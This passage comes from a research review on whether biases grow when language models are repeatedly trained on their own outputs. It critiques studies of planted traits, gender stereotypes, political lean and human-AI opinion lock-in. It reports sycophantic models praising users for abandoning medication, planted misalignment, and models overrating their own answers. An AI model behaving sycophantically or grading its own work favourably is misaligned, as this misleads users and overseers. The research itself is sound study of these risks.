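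They describe the amplification as inevitable, which is too strong. In the two-style example, about one learner in 22 still adopts B in the long run, because a misleading answer occasionally outweighs the prior. With long lessons, a chain that starts with B could keep it for many generations. The proof also assumes that every learner begins with the same prior. This holds if developers restart the model from the same weights each round, but not if they continue training from the latest weights.

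A bias can also change direction. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the original model each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when the first training text was perfectly regular, so the removal of noise alone does not explain the early rise.

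Keeping the best 70 per cent of the text in each generation sustained the structure, whereas keeping a random 70 per cent did not. A larger model selected the best passages by checking whether each conveyed its content clearly, so the result does not show that learners can maintain structure without outside judgement. The result also shows that stopping after three generations instead of ten could have led to the opposite conclusion.

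### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, carried out the broadest test so far of whether a trait grows when a model trains on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. They planted seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone;
- luck, a superstitious optimism;
- hopelessness;
- sycophancy;
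- misanthropy;
- misalignment, planted with examples of risky financial advice;
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

Training on a small set of examples of one trait produced the seed model. In each later cycle, the current model wrote new training data for the next model. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

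They used three training methods. In the first, the model imitated its predecessor's chat answers. In the second, it imitated documents its predecessor had written. In the third, DPO, it learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the initial model.

| Training method | Restarted from the initial model each cycle | Continued from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Growth rare and hard to reproduce | Similar pattern for hopelessness, the trait reported |
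| Imitating documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No clear growth in the one model tested |
| Preferring the latest model's answers | Almost no growth | Strong growth for luck and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very little for misalignment |

When the models imitated chat answers, small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. The luck score rose with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With more data, at 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles.

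Roe and colleagues then repeated several of these experiments with different random seeds. Amplification occurred in 43 of 170 runs that kept the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that also retrained the seed model. The second figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models had little to amplify. For hopelessness and sycophancy, whether the seed model acquired the trait at all could depend on two extra examples.

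Of the 12 cases with documents, five involved bliss, five involved pessimism about NVIDIA and two involved misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or declined with 50. Some of the document cases recurred when the researchers varied the batch size and learning rate, so not all of them were accidents of a single run.

### Why preferences push further than imitation

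Under continued DPO, luck and bliss grew across a wide range of settings. The reference policy moved with the model, so each round could build on the last. Each comparison also rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one, so traits that had already grown were reinforced further. This growth depended on raters always preferring the newer model, an assumption Roe and colleagues acknowledge is stylised. Real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme.

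Restarting from the initial model prevented nearly all of this growth, but this may depend on training being brief. If DPO fitted these comparisons exactly, each restarted cycle would multiply the previous shift in log-odds by 1/β, where β is the penalty weight. The experiments used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so the shift would have grown at least 2.5-fold per cycle. It did not, presumably because most runs made a single pass through no more than 160 comparisons. A trait grew in only one restarted set-up, which used a larger dataset and a learning rate that stayed high, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

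Models usually became less coherent as their biases grew. One model reached almost the maximum luck score with answers that were mostly lucky emojis, and another, whose hopelessness had been amplified, repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues describe this as a natural deterrent, since developers would notice a broken model. But sycophantic models stayed superficially fluent while they praised users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Coherence scores also remained fairly high under continued DPO, although sentences became much shorter.

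### Biases that did grow

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2 became increasingly right-leaning as they trained it repeatedly on its own text. The bias persisted when they used methods that reduced model collapse, the general loss of quality and variety in such training, and different sets of neurons were associated with the two problems. Model collapse therefore did not explain the bias. This is evidence against relying on incoherent text as a warning sign of growing bias.

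Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied stereotypes about gender and occupation in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies and then on biographies it had written itself. The model wrote these either by continuing a real biography from its first 30 tokens or by writing a new one after seeing three real examples. The table shows how unequally the model recognised the professions of men and women, with higher values meaning more unequal.

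| Training and source of text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

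The gap widened in the first round in all four cases, but it kept growing steadily in only some of them. With restarts and real openings, it jumped once and then fluctuated. With continued training and real examples, it rose and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model scored 24.6 per cent on a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the gap probably narrowed more because the model was damaged than because it had become fairer.

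Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely changed in the two cases with real openings. Their other main evidence, that the model became better at predicting text in every series, is weaker because they measured this on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict text it has written.

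Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to criticise and revise their own answers for up to ten rounds. The models' scores for their own work rose much faster than its quality, so their bias in favour of their own answers grew. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show that a preference in the weights would grow.

### When people learn from the model too

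Human feedback is an independent check on a model only if the people who give it have not learned their opinions from the model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that people and language models can lead each other to a confident false belief. The model learns from what people say, people learn from the model, and each treats its own opinion, repeated by the other, as new evidence.

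In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and many users estimate an unknown number. Every user makes a fresh observation in each round, so the truth is available to them all. With *N* participants including the adviser, the group locks in to a false estimate if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy.

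Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.11. The left-hand side is then 1.21, so an opinion gains 21 per cent in weight each time it passes from the users to the adviser and back. After 50 of these cycles, the earliest opinions count about 14,000 times as much as they did at first, while each user has made only about a hundred new observations. If both weights were 0.09, an opinion would lose 19 per cent of its weight in each cycle, and the new observations would outweigh the earliest opinions.

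The threshold looks easy to cross in a large group, but people may give an adviser less weight if they know how it forms its views. The model also assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting. A developer could reduce it by collecting judgements from people who have not seen the adviser's answers, or by using tests that do not depend on opinion.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. In one run, opinions that started in two camps were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. The simulated people followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not show how real people behave.

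In real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions of GPT came out. Diversity rose in some cases, which they suggest may be because users learned to do more with the models. The data are consistent with a feedback loop, but other changes around a release could have had the same effect.

### Why the findings differ

One likely reason for the difference is that the biases had different origins. Roe and colleagues planted the traits they studied and usually restarted from a model without them. Iterated learning predicts that such a trait will fade as the chain returns to the initial model's prior, and that more data per round will slow the loss. Both predictions roughly match the results for imitation. But the occupational stereotypes were already in the pretrained model, so a restart could not remove them.

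Even so, sampling from the prior cannot explain why the gender gap grew beyond its initial level. The gap was 10.3 in the pretrained model and 13.2 after training on human biographies, but it rose above 18 at some point in all four series. A chain that favours the most probable option could overshoot like this. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. This may have contributed, but they did not compare temperatures in the training experiments.

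The studies also differ in selection. Imitation copies the previous model's tendencies with some loss, whereas DPO rewards whatever distinguishes that model from an earlier one. Selection can also work against a bias, as the quality filter did against the loss of structure in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment. Restarts made the largest difference under DPO. When models only imitated text, some biases grew despite restarts, and some planted traits did not grow even without them.

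Fresh human text did not reliably stop biases from growing. In the gender experiment, every biography began with real text or followed real examples, yet the gap still widened. Such text helps only if it contains evidence against the bias, and a few opening words may contain little evidence about whether the model should associate nursing with women.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. The clearest growth under plain imitation appeared in GPT-2 and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while Roe and colleagues used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The studies also differed in the biases examined, the data and the number of training examples, so the contrast does not show that larger models resist amplification.

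The measures differ too. A trait that rose from 20 to 30 points would have grown by half but would not meet the 15-point threshold. Some seed models already scored above 80, and any that started above 85 could not meet it. The count of 12 runs in 270 therefore shows that large increases were rare in those experiments, but not whether smaller ones were. The occupational study has the opposite weakness, because it reports changes of a few points when its scores sometimes moved by three or four points between neighbouring rounds.

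A better test would follow a planted bias and an existing one in the same large model, with and without restarts, using the same amount of data in each case. It would compare imitation with preference training, and include both raters who know the right answer and raters who share the bias. It would also train the restarted models for longer, to see whether restarts still prevent the biases from growing. None of these experiments inferred a reward from the learner's behaviour in every round and trained the learner on it, so testing that loop would need another arm in which the inferred reward replaces the raters.
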